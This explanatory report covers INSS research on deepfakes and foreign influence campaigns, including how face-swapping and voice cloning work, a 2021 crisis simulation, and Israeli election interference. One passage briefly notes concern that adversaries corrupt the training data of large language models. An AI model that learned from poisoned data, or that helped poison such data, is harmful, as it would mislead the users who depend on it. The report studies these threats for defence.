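# David Siman-Tov and the INSS on deepfakes as a threat to national security

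## Siman-Tov, his institute and its studies of deepfakes

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Security officials began discussing deepfakes around 2019, when the heads of the American intelligence agencies raised them at a Senate hearing on worldwide threats. They feared that a forged video of a leader could mislead the public or the people who make decisions about war and policing. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv, has published at least three studies of that danger.

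David Siman-Tov is a senior researcher at INSS. According to the institute's biography of him, he is a lieutenant colonel in the reserves and spent 25 years in Israeli military intelligence. He is also deputy head of the Institute for the Research of the Methodology of Intelligence and co-edits the journal *Intelligence in Theory and in Practice*. Much of his writing is about cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to change how an adversary's public or leaders perceive events, and so how they act.

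Siman-Tov mostly writes about influence campaigns. *The ISNAD Campaign in the Israel–Iran War* (Siman-Tov, 2025) dealt with an online network that tries to undermine stability in Israel. Israel's State Comptroller (2026), the government auditor, reported that the network had between 300 and 1,000 fake profiles on X alone and sent thousands of messages between December 2023 and August 2024, all meant to turn Israeli opinion towards ending the Gaza war on terms that suited Hamas. *Foreign Interference and Iranian Influence on Social Networks in Israel* (Orpaz and Siman-Tov, 2024) covered Iranian activity from 2020 to 2022 and found that the foreign operators did not favour any one group or agenda in Israeli society.

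Siman-Tov wrote none of the INSS's deepfake studies. His page at the institute lists no recent titles on the subject, and searches under the usual Hebrew spellings of his name found no text on synthetic media signed by him, though one may exist.

### Who wrote the deepfake studies

Inbal Orpaz, Siman-Tov's co-author on Iran, wrote the first study, *Deepfake*, published in November 2020. Orpaz (2020) asked why a technology that officials had declared a threat to national security had not yet caused a serious incident. Her tentative answer was that people who want to spread lies have simpler means that work just as well.

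The longest study is Memorandum 220, from February 2022, by Liran Antebi with the research assistant Noam Rahamim. Antebi ran the INSS programme on advanced technologies and national security. *A Fake or Real Threat?* (Antebi, 2022) surveys the technology, its uses and the laws against it, and reports on a simulation in October 2021 in which experts advised a prime minister about a faked video. The appendix lists Siman-Tov among 30 participants, which is his only documented part in these studies. The simulation ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not disclose who said it, so no recommendation in the memorandum can be attributed to him. Antebi and Rahamim take sole responsibility for the text.

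The third study, *Deep Fake in Swords of Iron* (Ram and Antebi, 2023), is a short paper on fakes in the war between Israel and Hamas and what they meant for Israel's public diplomacy. Ram and Antebi wrote it about a month into the war. Yael Ram was then a doctoral student in international relations at the Hebrew University.

The three studies sometimes differ on how serious the threat is. Antebi writes that American intelligence agencies marked deepfakes in 2019 as the greatest strategic threat to national security. In Orpaz's account of the same hearing, the agency heads named deepfakes together with other technological developments, among them influence campaigns on social media. Antebi's stronger version makes deepfakes sound like a unique threat, which Orpaz doubted.

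### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake". It dates from 2017, when someone on Reddit used deep learning to put the faces of famous women onto performers in pornographic films. Pornography remained the main use for years. Orpaz cites an October 2019 count by Deeptrace, a company that detects deepfakes, which found more than 14,000 deepfake videos online, nearly double the number seven months earlier. Of these, 96 percent were pornographic. In the non-pornographic ones on YouTube, only 12 percent of the people shown were politicians.

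A cheapfake is a forgery made without AI, by simple edits such as cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. The best-known example, from May 2019, is a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that somebody slowed down so that she seemed drunk or demented. YouTube removed the clip, but Facebook left it up, saying it broke no rule.

An Israeli clip from March 2020 took even less work to make. On election day, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu shared a recording of his rival Benny Gantz, who led the Blue and White party. Gantz had told supporters that if they did not put Blue and White in the ballot boxes, they would get a fourth election, but the clip left out the second half of the sentence. In Hebrew, the remaining words can sound like a statement that "we" won't be voting Blue and White, and several news outlets presented them as a slip of the tongue.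 The elections committee fined Netanyahu's party 7,500 shekels and ordered it to take the clip down.

Because of these cases, Orpaz doubts that a campaign would pay for a synthetic video when simple editing will do. She also points to a Facebook campaign that posed as the work of former left-wingers who now backed Netanyahu. Its makers did use computer-generated faces, but only as profile pictures, and so carelessly that one was the illustration from a Wikipedia article on image synthesis.

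Part of her argument is that a good deepfake takes more effort than cutting or slowing a clip. That was true in 2020, but the gap has since narrowed a great deal. She also argues that an audience that wants to believe something doesn't need high production values, and cheaper software doesn't weaken that point.

Official definitions of deepfakes are still somewhat unsettled. The glossary of the State Comptroller's report describes deepfake technology as altering images or videos so that nobody can tell they are forged. Antebi's definition requires only that the forgery be hard, and sometimes impossible, to recognise. Her wording fits the evidence better, since many deepfakes are crude and a video should still count as a deepfake after somebody spots the forgery. The glossary also leaves out sound, although some of the costliest deepfakes on record have been voices on the telephone.

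### How the forgeries work

Face-swapping is the most common method for making deepfake videos. The forger needs pictures or footage of the person being impersonated, and a base video in which an actor says or does what that person should seem to say or do. The software cuts the face out of each frame and processes it with an autoencoder, a type of neural network.

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses a picture of a face, which may consist of tens of thousands of numbers, into a code of perhaps a few dozen. The decoder tries to rebuild the picture from this code. Training adjusts both halves together until the output matches the input. Because the code is so short, it can hold only the essentials, such as the pose of the head and the expression.

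The forger trains one autoencoder on the actor's face and another on the target's. Then comes the swap: the software encodes a frame of the actor but sends the code to the decoder that has only ever rebuilt the target. Out comes the target's face with the actor's expression, which the software fits back onto the actor's body. (For this to work, the same code has to mean the same expression for both people, so programs generally train a single encoder on both faces.)

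A second technique, the generative adversarial network, can generate faces of people who don't exist. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. It pairs a generator, which produces an image from a random number, with a discriminator, which tries to tell real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the generator when the discriminator is right and the discriminator when it is wrong. After thousands or millions of rounds, the discriminator is wrong about half the time, and the forger can use the generator on its own. Antebi wrote that, as of 2022, the method needed enormous amounts of training data and worked better for still images than for video.

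In voice cloning, a model similarly learns the sound of a person's voice from recordings and can then read out any text in that voice. The recordings don't need to be long. The same technique can give a voice back to patients who have lost theirs to a disease such as ALS. In March 2019, the head of an English energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent firm, down to the accent and intonation, and sent $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He became suspicious only at the third call, because of the number it came from.

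### What a fake costs

Antebi describes three ways to get a fake video in 2021. People could make one themselves with desktop software, which usually required some programming and a powerful graphics processor. They could also order one through an online portal, or hire a maker who advertised on a forum or marketplace. The average price was between 3 and about 30 dollars a video, a range she takes from a 2019 report by Deeptrace. The customer had to supply plenty of footage of the target.

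For that money the customer got a simple clip. A fake that even specialists would struggle to detect still required expensive computing and experienced makers. Antebi reasoned that where a fake could have political effect, some interested parties, including international actors, would have the means to pay for a good one.

That was a fair description of 2021, but deepfakes have since become easier to make. By November 2023, Ram and Antebi were calling the tools cheap and relatively easy to use, and the results difficult, if not impossible, to tell from authentic material. More recently, Israel's National Cyber Directorate warned that criminals now imitate both the face and the voice of an executive, a doctor or a lawyer in live video calls, as Ynetnews reported in *Deepfake video scams emerge as a major cyber threat in Israel*. Cases rose by 118 percent in 2024, and the directorate's biometric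 unit believes the technology has gone from experiment to mass weapon.

A live call is harder to fake than a recorded clip, because the forger cannot correct a bad frame afterwards. If ordinary fraudsters can fake one convincingly, an analyst in 2026 should not take a polished video as a sign that a state is involved. The INSS studies contain no price newer than the 3 to 30 dollars, though price was probably never the obstacle for a well-funded intelligence service.

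### National security in a narrow and a broad sense

Whether deepfakes threaten national security depends partly on what "national security" means. In the narrow sense that Antebi sets out, national security is a nation's ability to protect its citizens and its internal values from threats such as hostile states and terrorist organisations. The broad sense comes from a 1994 United Nations Development Programme report, which called it "human security", and covers economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. Antebi adopts the broad sense, arguing that citizens of developed democracies expect the state to secure their livelihood, health and personal safety as well as their borders, an expectation that the coronavirus pandemic had made very visible.

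This choice affects which cases count as security matters in her study. In April 2018, supporters of India's ruling party spread a pornographic deepfake of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub. She stopped working for months and afterwards censored her own views for fear that it would circulate again. Under the broad definition this is a security matter, since it damaged both a person's safety and the freedom of the press. Under the narrow one it is a serious crime but hardly a security matter, and the same is true of the telephone fraud against the English energy company.

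Nearly all of the harm that Antebi could document by early 2022 was of this broad kind. She knew of no case in which a state had successfully used a deepfake video to sway another country's politics or security. Her evidence therefore gives fairly strong support to the claim that deepfakes threaten national security in the broad sense, but the claim that they do so in the narrow sense then rested on scenarios.

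### Influence and interference

In *A Conceptual Failure*, a paper that criticises Israel's handling of foreign interference, Siman-Tov and Fridman (2026) object to calling a threat "foreign influence". Ofer Fridman is a senior lecturer at King's College London. States and organisations always try to influence one another, and much of this is legitimate. Their example is an international body that gives grants to support disadvantaged groups in Israel. Influence becomes interference, they write, when the target state perceives it as contrary to its values, norms or laws. The usual technical term is foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI).

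This definition does not depend on whether the content is true or what technology is used. The doctored Gantz recording was a deception, but it was not foreign interference because an Israeli prime minister spread it. An Iranian operator who poses as an Israeli activist and posts only accurate news may well be interfering. A deepfake counts as foreign interference if a foreign actor is behind it and the target state sees it as a breach. It is then one more instrument of interference, like the fake profiles and planted messages.

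The definition's weak point is the word "perceives", which would let a government call foreign criticism interference simply because it took offence. Siman-Tov and Fridman ask that any countermeasures protect freedom of expression, transparency and public oversight. These safeguards would limit the abuse, but they are not part of the definition.

Siman-Tov and Fridman do not discuss deepfakes, but they are concerned about data poisoning, in which an adversary tries to corrupt the data that large language models learn from. People increasingly put their questions to chatbots built on these models. Siman-Tov and Fridman expect the struggle over chatbots to go on alongside the one over social networks, which remain a primary arena for interference.

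## How a faked video of leaders could set off a security crisis

In the October 2021 simulation, a deepfake brought a country to the edge of war within a day, a kind of crisis that Antebi had not found in the real world. The experts came from public relations and the media, crisis management, technology, law and policy. They sat in three groups, each playing a team of outside specialists whom the prime minister had called in at short notice. The organisers set the story two weeks ahead, on 21 October 2021, so that participants could imagine a near future in familiar circumstances.

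### The scenario

The story opens after two weeks of political crisis over Jerusalem, caused by the provocative behaviour of some opposition politicians. The king of Jordan has condemned it, the United States and Europe have demanded restraint, and violent demonstrations have broken out in Jerusalem and on the Gaza border.

Early in the morning, a video spreads on social networks and through many WhatsApp and Telegram groups. It shows a small meeting of the leaders of Israel's right-wing parties, including Naftali Bennett, then prime minister. A well-known member of parliament from the religious right calls for ending the Palestinian issue "once and for all" and for going armed to al-Aqsa, the mosque on the hill in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount. Everyone in the room applauds loudly, and Bennett adds that there is a limit to compromise.

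Within hours, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reports that far-right activists are organising to force their way into the Temple Mount. Hamas and Hezbollah threaten to fire on central Israel that evening unless the government apologises, eases the conditions for Muslim prayer at the site and keeps Jews out. Thousands of Israelis, some with firearms, are planning to riot in most of the country's cities. Western leaders and friendly Arab and Muslim states demand a clarification and an apology. The established media have not yet run the clip, but their editors are debating how to present it.

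The chain of events is plausible partly because the people in it could react to one another as well as to the video. Hamas could use the clip as grounds for an ultimatum without believing it, and proving the clip false would not automatically end the ultimatum.

But the organisers wrote the extremists, the ultimatum and the riots into the story, so the exercise is no evidence that a fake would have these effects. All three groups played advisers and nobody played Hamas or the crowd, so the groups never found out how either would respond to their advice. An exercise like this can show what experienced people would recommend, where they would disagree and which tools they would need but not have. The participants had relevant experience. They included a former chief censor and a former head of the information directorate in the prime minister's office, though 12 of the 30 worked at INSS itself.

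### Advice for the first hours

The organisers asked each group how the prime minister could prevent or limit the escalation, using only steps he could take at once. The most common answer was a fast denial backed by evidence. The politicians in the clip should put out a short, plain and honest statement, back it with technical proof of the forgery and spread it as widely as possible. (Under the Chatham House Rule, Antebi attaches no names to these views, Siman-Tov's included.)

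This advice depends on the prime minister knowing that the video is fake. In the scenario, he knows because he never attended such a meeting. He can deny it without waiting for a laboratory to analyze the video, and he can be sure that nobody will produce evidence that he was there. If the fake had shown the leader of Hezbollah ordering an attack, the Israeli government could not have been so certain and might have spent the first hours working out whether the recording was genuine. The exercise did not cover this case, which is probably harder.

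The participants assumed that every editor would want to broadcast the clip and would do so. They therefore thought the government should ask broadcasters to add a prominent watermark labeling it as fake. Some thought this would educate viewers in the long run even if it achieved nothing that day. The participants had less faith in court orders and censorship, because neither would stop people from forwarding the clip in messaging apps. One participant suggested shifting public discussion to the social networks' responsibility for the tension, but most doubted that this would calm anyone.

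The groups also advised the government to prepare for a series of videos. They reasoned that a high-quality deepfake probably comes from a state or another powerful actor, who could easily make more. The advice still applies even though that premise no longer holds, because cheap tools let almost anyone release a second fake as soon as the first is denied.

### What the experts disagreed about

Some participants thought a denial would achieve little. "Whoever wants to go up to the Temple Mount will go up," one said, and another said the clip had already had its influence. Others replied that a denial was worth making because it would reach people who were still undecided. In her executive summary, Antebi agrees that a denial is worth making but warns that it will work only on the undecided.

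These two views differ little. Committed extremists might well storm the site whatever the prime minister said, but a denial would be addressed mainly to the editors in the scenario who are still making up their minds and the foreign governments that have asked for clarification.

The participants disagreed more sharply over whether the state should respond with a deepfake of its own. A few proposed quickly making a convincing video in which leaders of the terrorist organisations threatening Israel say outrageous things. The government would label it as fake and use it to ridicule the first video by showing how easily anyone can make one. A considerable number objected that a government should not legitimise fakery by using it, and the participants never reached agreement. Yet in the executive summary, Antebi lists the idea as an option and omits the objection, so someone who reads only the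 summary could mistake a minority proposal for agreed advice. The objectors seem to have the better case, because people who forward a clip can crop out its label, and Israel would then have circulated a forged statement by an enemy leader in the middle of an ultimatum.

Some of the groups also considered whether it mattered who had made the video, and the organisers gave each of them a different source, either a state or a non-state actor. Their advice on handling the crisis inside Israel was much the same, but their advice on diplomacy differed. Proof of the source could help Israel persuade other countries to condemn whoever had spread the video instead of joining the condemnation of Israel. Because no group worked through both kinds of source, some of the difference may come from the people in the groups. The difference still makes sense, because a rioter in Haifa has little reason to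 care which country made the clip, while a foreign ministry has to decide whom to blame.

### Whether a deepfake differs from older forgeries

Many participants saw the video as similar to other dangers of fast, massive sharing on social networks and messaging apps, rather than as a new kind of threat. Some said that people spread false rumours in ancient Rome, and others that impostors could already use silicone masks. A considerable number disagreed and called the deepfake something new, with a potential influence that the human mind struggles to grasp. But only a few suggested that a video of the prime minister might do more harm than a similar forged text or still picture.

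Antebi offers three possible explanations. A sophisticated deepfake and a cheapfake may have a similar effect. People may not yet understand what is special about deepfakes. Or the effects may differ but call for the same government response, which was what the organisers had asked about. They never asked the participants directly whether video made a difference, so the exercise can't show which explanation is right.

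Antebi still thinks deepfakes deserve separate attention. She compares them with drones, which sceptics also once doubted were a threat, and countermeasures against drones arrived seven to ten years late. The comparison is a reason to prepare early, though it doesn't show that the threat from deepfakes will grow in the same way.

### When a fake would work

Antebi thinks a faked video must be convincing and also come out in the right situation. She describes three: the person shown cannot deny it, it contains a call that leads to immediate action, or there is no time to check it, as on the eve of an election. In the body of the memorandum, any one of these is enough. In the executive summary, she combines the first two, so a call to immediate action counts only if the person shown cannot deny the video.

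In the institute's own scenario, Bennett could have denied the clip within minutes, so under the stricter version only the shortage of time would have made it dangerous.

One of Antebi's own cases suggests that releasing a fake at a critical moment isn't enough to make it succeed. Days before the 2018 election for governor of São Paulo, a video appeared to show the leading candidate, João Doria, having sex with five women. Doria had campaigned on family values. He called the video a fake and won, as expected from polls taken before it appeared.

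In March 2022, a month after the memorandum, a deepfake showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Ram and Antebi call the Russia-Ukraine war the most prominent test, until the Gaza war, of using deepfakes to sway opinion in an international conflict. The video called for immediate action in the middle of an invasion, and it failed. Its failure fits the stricter version of the conditions, because Zelensky was addressing the country by video almost daily and could easily deny it. Ukrainians may also have been unwilling to surrender whatever they saw, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

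In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread similar deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), but view counts alone don't show whether they changed anyone's mind or led anyone to stop fighting.

### Crowds and officials

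In November 2023, Antebi said that nobody had yet observed a deepfake directly inciting action, except in finance, where fraudsters use time pressure to get people to transfer money (Nechin, 2023, *'Similar to a Virus'*). Her memorandum describes a case from January 2020, when a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates took a call from someone with the voice of a company director he had spoken to before. Forged emails from the director and a lawyer supported the story of an acquisition, and the thieves stole $35 million. Deepfakes suit this kind of fraud because the request is urgent and the real director doesn't know there is anything to deny. A video meant for millions of people is far more likely to reach the person it impersonates, who can then deny it.

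In August 2025, a widely shared video seemed to show Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden on the state. In the real speech, she had called teachers' low pay a challenge for the state's finances and asked whether the state should cover all of it. She denied the remark on 19 August, according to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025). Twelve days later, looters ransacked her house. A witness quoted by DW saw dozens of motorcycles carrying two or three people each, and then a second group of about 150 people.

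None of Antebi's conditions held here. The minister could deny the video and did, the reported remark was an insult and not a call to action, and the public had almost two weeks to check it. Ika Idris, a social media researcher at Monash University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* that the clip seemed true to the experience of many Indonesians, who already felt that the elite looked down on them. The correction therefore made little difference, and even university professors shared the clip.

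But the video was only one of several causes. Suhenda (2025) reported in *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian officials’ homes as unrest escalates* that the protests began over a housing allowance of about $3,000 a month for members of parliament. They grew after a police vehicle killed a motorcycle taxi driver, Affan Kurniawan, on 28 August. Asialink's *Behind Indonesia’s days of unrest* identifies his death as the moment when the outrage boiled over. In the posts that Idris and her colleagues analysed, anger peaked between 28 and 30 August, well after the video had appeared.

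Crowds looted other homes that weekend. One belonged to a lawmaker who really had insulted people calling for parliament's dissolution, and another to a lawmaker who had been smeared with an old dancing clip and a false caption. Looting followed a genuine insult, a cheapfake and an alleged deepfake, which gives some support to the participants who saw little new in deepfakes. The minister's video may not have been a deepfake at all. She called it one but also said that somebody had spliced it together from her speech, which would make it a cheapfake if no AI was involved. Antebi's remark is still literally true, since the video fed the anger but didn't directly incite the looting. But her list of conditions looks incomplete because it leaves out how well a fake fits what people already resent.

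Two further cases from December 2025 involved officials. Neither fake was a deepfake in the strict sense, because neither made a real person seem to say or do something. The first was an AI-generated news report of a coup in France. An African head of state saw it and wrote to President Emmanuel Macron asking what was going on, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’* reported that it had more than 16 million views. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made it, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025).

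The second fake led officials to act before they knew the truth. After a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture spread online that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half for inspections, disrupting 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the transport minister Lord Hendy said that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report. The case closely fits Antebi's conditions because the picture called for immediate action and nobody could refute it without going to look.

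Stopping the trains was a low-risk precaution. An army that receives a convincing picture of an enemy deployment faces a similar choice, but if it raises its alert level, the other side may take that as preparation for an attack. Antebi says Chinese researchers used generative adversarial networks in 2017 to alter satellite images, for example by adding nonexistent bridges. Todd Myers, an automation specialist at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said American forces could defeat the technique but would need duplicate sets of satellite images and other evidence for comparison.

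## How fabricated material erodes public trust

Deepfakes can also do harm slowly, without setting off a crisis. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they may stop believing genuine recordings. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described one form of this harm, the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. A politician filmed taking a bribe, for example, can call the video a deepfake. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) follows Chesney and Citron in arguing that the dividend grows as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes.

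The excuse can work because innocent and guilty people make the same denial. When João Doria called the sex video in São Paulo a fake, he said what he would have said if it had been real. A viewer who can't examine the file has to guess how common such forgeries are. Someone who thinks one clip in a hundred is forged will probably ignore the denial, while someone who thinks half are forged has little reason to believe the video over the politician. So the liar's dividend depends on how many fakes people think there are, and publicity about deepfakes can raise that estimate even when few are circulating.

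The best-known case comes from Gabon. President Ali Bongo fell ill in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. At New Year the government released a video address to show that he was recovering. He looked stiff and hardly blinked, and some of his opponents called the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and announced that they were taking power. Loyal forces defeated them within hours. Nobody has proved the video was forged, and Bongo had suffered a stroke, which could explain how he looked.

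The suspicion of a deepfake probably only added to a crisis that the government had already created by saying so little about Bongo's health. In their broadcast, the soldiers said the address had strengthened doubts about whether he was fit to govern. That complaint makes sense even if the video was genuine, because it showed a visibly ill man. Gabon differs from the textbook case because the president wanted people to believe the recording and his opponents gained from the doubt.

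### Genuine footage that people rejected

Something similar happened to Benjamin Netanyahu in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Rumours of his death spread on social media, people dismissed genuine footage of him as AI-made, and he posted a video to prove that he was alive. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the Canadian group, as saying that anyone who understands manipulation techniques can exploit such suspicion. He also said that the risk "cuts both ways"; the group had earlier found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Netanyahu had to prove that he was alive even though Israel has a free press and an active opposition, which Gabon largely lacked.

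Twomey and colleagues looked for this kind of doubt in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They collected 4,869 tweets, posted between 1 January and 1 August 2022, that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". They then read them and sorted them by theme. Much of the misinformation came from people who claimed that real media were deepfakes. Some users had lost faith in all footage from the war, and some believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them.

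Some of the scepticism was healthy, including advice on how to check a clip. In a summary of the study for The Conversation, the researchers distinguish two kinds of false accusation. Some people called low-tech fakes "deepfakes", such as real videos with false subtitles or scenes from earlier wars. Others used the word for genuine videos of events in Ukraine, which is the more serious mistake.

In June 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna said they had been tricked by a deepfake video call from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv, Vitali Klitschko. Twomey and colleagues think it more likely that the pranksters reused clips from an earlier interview, or perhaps altered the lip movements. They warn that when officials and journalists call an ordinary trick a deepfake, they make people more afraid of the technology.

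The study is good evidence that this kind of doubt exists, but it can't show how common it was. The researchers searched for the word "deepfakes", so everyone in the sample was already talking about them. They also left out tweets in Russian and Ukrainian, so many of the people closest to the war are missing. A user who called a real video fake may have distrusted Zelensky long before hearing of deepfakes.

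A government that answers a deepfake with a labelled one of its own, as proposed in the INSS simulation, may itself damage public trust. In April 2022, Ukraine released an educational deepfake in which Vladimir Putin walked through Mariupol and described Russian war crimes. Twomey and colleagues later wrote that such videos might have been counterproductive because they made viewers suspicious of real media. They also cite an experiment in which training helped people to spot deepfakes but made them 9 percent worse at recognising genuine material.

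### What foreign campaigns in Israel consist of

Siman-Tov's own evidence concerns Israelis' trust in their institutions and in one another. It comes from four studies of foreign interference that he wrote or co-wrote between August 2025 and November 2026. The studies deal much more with fake people than with fake footage.

The first two studies deal with ISNAD, the network of volunteers linked to the Muslim Brotherhood. For the August 2025 paper, Siman-Tov searched social media for phrases that recurred from 13 June 2025, when the 12-day war between Israel and Iran began, and grouped accounts that posted nearly identical texts. He found hundreds of fake profiles on X and dozens more on Facebook and TikTok. The volunteers, mainly in Turkey and Egypt, don't need to know Hebrew because a Telegram bot sends them short texts copied from real Israeli posts, with Arabic translations. They paste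 the texts as replies to journalists, politicians and protest leaders.

AI had a modest role in that operation. The organisers used it to produce many slightly different versions of a message, so that a search for repeated wording would miss them. Siman-Tov's own method relied on repeated wording, so he may well have undercounted the accounts that used AI most. He gives no figure for how much of the content was synthetic.

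According to Ifrah (2026), in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*, ISNAD's accounts also spread doctored images of burning buildings during the June 2025 war to exaggerate the destruction in Israel. Ifrah doesn't say whether the images were made with AI or were cheapfakes, which are made without it.

In *The ISNAD Campaign Against Israel* (2026), Siman-Tov and Reut David, a research assistant at INSS, followed the ISNAD network from the Gaza ceasefire in October 2025 until January 2026. They read its Telegram channels, the X account of its leader, Ezzeldeen Devidar, and various fake X accounts. With the war over, the network could no longer campaign to end it and adopted what it called "sociological warfare", a long effort to wear down social cohesion and trust in the state. Its accounts portrayed the government as an enemy of its own citizens,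 called for civil disobedience and even civil war, and encouraged Israelis to emigrate. These tactics don't require forged recordings, and Siman-Tov and David don't discuss AI-made content.

Deepfakes appear only in the third study, INSS's *Iran's Strategic Communications in the Campaign*. Siman-Tov wrote it with Danny Citrinowicz and David in March 2026, during that year's war with Iran. They report that Iran used deepfakes and other AI tools to fabricate scenes of damaged infrastructure and military success, and used language models to write posts for fake profiles. Many of these scenes, like the fake report of a French coup, would not be deepfakes in the strict sense.

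The numbers in that paper come from the company Cyabra, which identified more than 37,000 "manipulative or AI-based" items with over 145 million views, about 72 percent of them on TikTok. The category mixes AI-made material with other kinds of manipulation, so the share of synthetic content is unknown. The views came from a campaign aimed at world opinion, and the paper doesn't say how many were Israeli.

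The fourth study covers the Israeli election of 27 October 2026. INSS's page about Siman-Tov, *David Siman-Tov*, dates the study 1 November and lists it as a joint publication with FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts. Five days before the vote, Mako's *Millions Were Exposed to Her Inciting Content* (2026) described what is evidently the same report and named Siman-Tov and five co-authors. The report draws on INSS's monitoring of ISNAD on X, FakeReporter's records, and research by the companies Golden Owl, Alethea and ClearSky.

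They found ISNAD, Iran and the Russian operation Doppelganger all active in Israeli debate, with no evidence that the three coordinated. They judged that the main aim was to wear down trust in state institutions, the election and other groups of Israelis, and that helping one camp win was secondary at most. Most of the activity had begun before the election campaign, and they expected it to continue afterwards.

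Mako reported on "Miriam Kozak", a fake X account that was foreign and possibly Iranian. It gained more than 20,000 followers, and its posts had millions of views. The same persona ran a Facebook group that claimed to support the lawmaker Naama Lazimi and posted inflammatory AI-generated content. X removed the account in mid-October, after FakeReporter complained. The false identity probably mattered more than the AI, because readers thought they were hearing from an Israeli. Mako does not report what share of the content overall was made with AI.

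### Whether the campaigns changed opinion

None of this research measured a change in opinion. In August 2025, Siman-Tov wrote that ISNAD's impact was hard to assess and that it seemed not to have penetrated the Israeli media during the June war. Six months later, he and David had too little data to judge its effect on public discourse, and they thought ISNAD was less visible in the mainstream media than during the Gaza war. The March 2026 paper counts views and interactions, which show exposure but not persuasion. For the election, mako reports the campaigns' aims and reach but no measured effect on trust.

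Fabricated material often had little reach. Ynet's *Iran’s propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel — in Hebrew* counted more than 2,300 ISNAD posts and comments in the first ten days of the 2026 war, with over 660,000 impressions, or fewer than 300 each. But an average can hide the few posts that matter. The influencer Yoav Eliassi, for example, shared a post by a fake "Nira Levy". FakeReporter told Ifrah that nearly one-fifth of the disinformation campaigns it had identified got some of their material into the Israeli media as genuine information.

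Siman-Tov's colleagues Ophir Barel, Vera Michlin-Shapir and Milàn Czerny had reached a similar result for Russia in INSS's *Russian Influence in Israel During the War in Gaza* (2024). They examined Doppelganger, which publishes false articles on copies of real news sites. On one night in November 2023, more than 2,000 fake X accounts posted 3,000 links to such articles in Hebrew. Russian material sometimes reached the mainstream media, but the researchers found no substantial change in Israeli public discourse.

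The late reports from the 2026 election are also inconclusive. *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (Rad, 2026) reported that Shin Bet said on 22 October it had removed several accounts that were trying to influence the vote. Shin Bet did not name a country. Walla's *Report: Iran Tried to Interfere in Israel's Election* (2026) noted that there was no evidence that the Iranian attempts had affected the results.

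Siman-Tov told Ifrah that such campaigns need only plant the idea that the election is rigged, so changing the result may not have been the aim. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* reported that 49.4 percent of Israelis already expected foreign interference, and an even larger share, 56.5 percent, expected domestic actors to try to influence the results improperly. These figures show widespread suspicion, but they don't show that foreign campaigns caused it.

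Exposing a campaign can also spread distrust. Siman-Tov and Fridman claim that, more often than not, a foreign campaign achieves its aim only after someone exposes and labels it. They cite no data for this, but a case from the summer of 2026 shows how it could happen. An account named "Daniel Omer" posted an image of Netanyahu and his wife surrounded by menacing soldiers, with a caption wishing them the fate of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu and his wife, who were executed in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters circulated it as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter linked the account to an Iranian operation.

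That correction cleared real Israelis of writing the post, but it also made the public aware that an angry account on X may belong to a foreign agent. People can then dismiss a genuine critic as a bot, much as a politician dismisses a genuine video as fake. The signs of a fake account that Siman-Tov and David list could make this worse, because they include a name made up of two first names and a user bio, and plenty of real people presumably have both. Researchers who publish on interference can't entirely avoid this problem, but not publishing would leave the fake accounts in place.

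### Whether trusted institutions limit the damage

Gavin Wilde, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025). He accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but argues that the remedy can lie in better institutional backstops rather than digital ones. A backstop here is whatever people rely on when they can't judge a recording for themselves.

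The case for this view is that viewers have rarely had to rely on the picture alone. They can ask who filmed an event, who published the footage and whether other witnesses agree. Fakery is also much older than AI, and *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) discusses its role over the centuries. If courts, newsrooms and election officials check evidence carefully and explain how, people can believe a true recording without being able to prove it themselves. The Zelensky surrender video failed quickly, which fits this view, since Ukrainians had other ways to find out whether their president had surrendered.

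That video also exposed a weakness, because hackers had placed it on a real Ukrainian news site. Tech Policy Press' *In Post Authenticity AI Age Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* raises a more general objection, that the backstop works only while people regard the institutions as legitimate, and their legitimacy is eroding. Someone who distrusts the issuer of a certificate of authenticity, for example, has little reason to rely on it.

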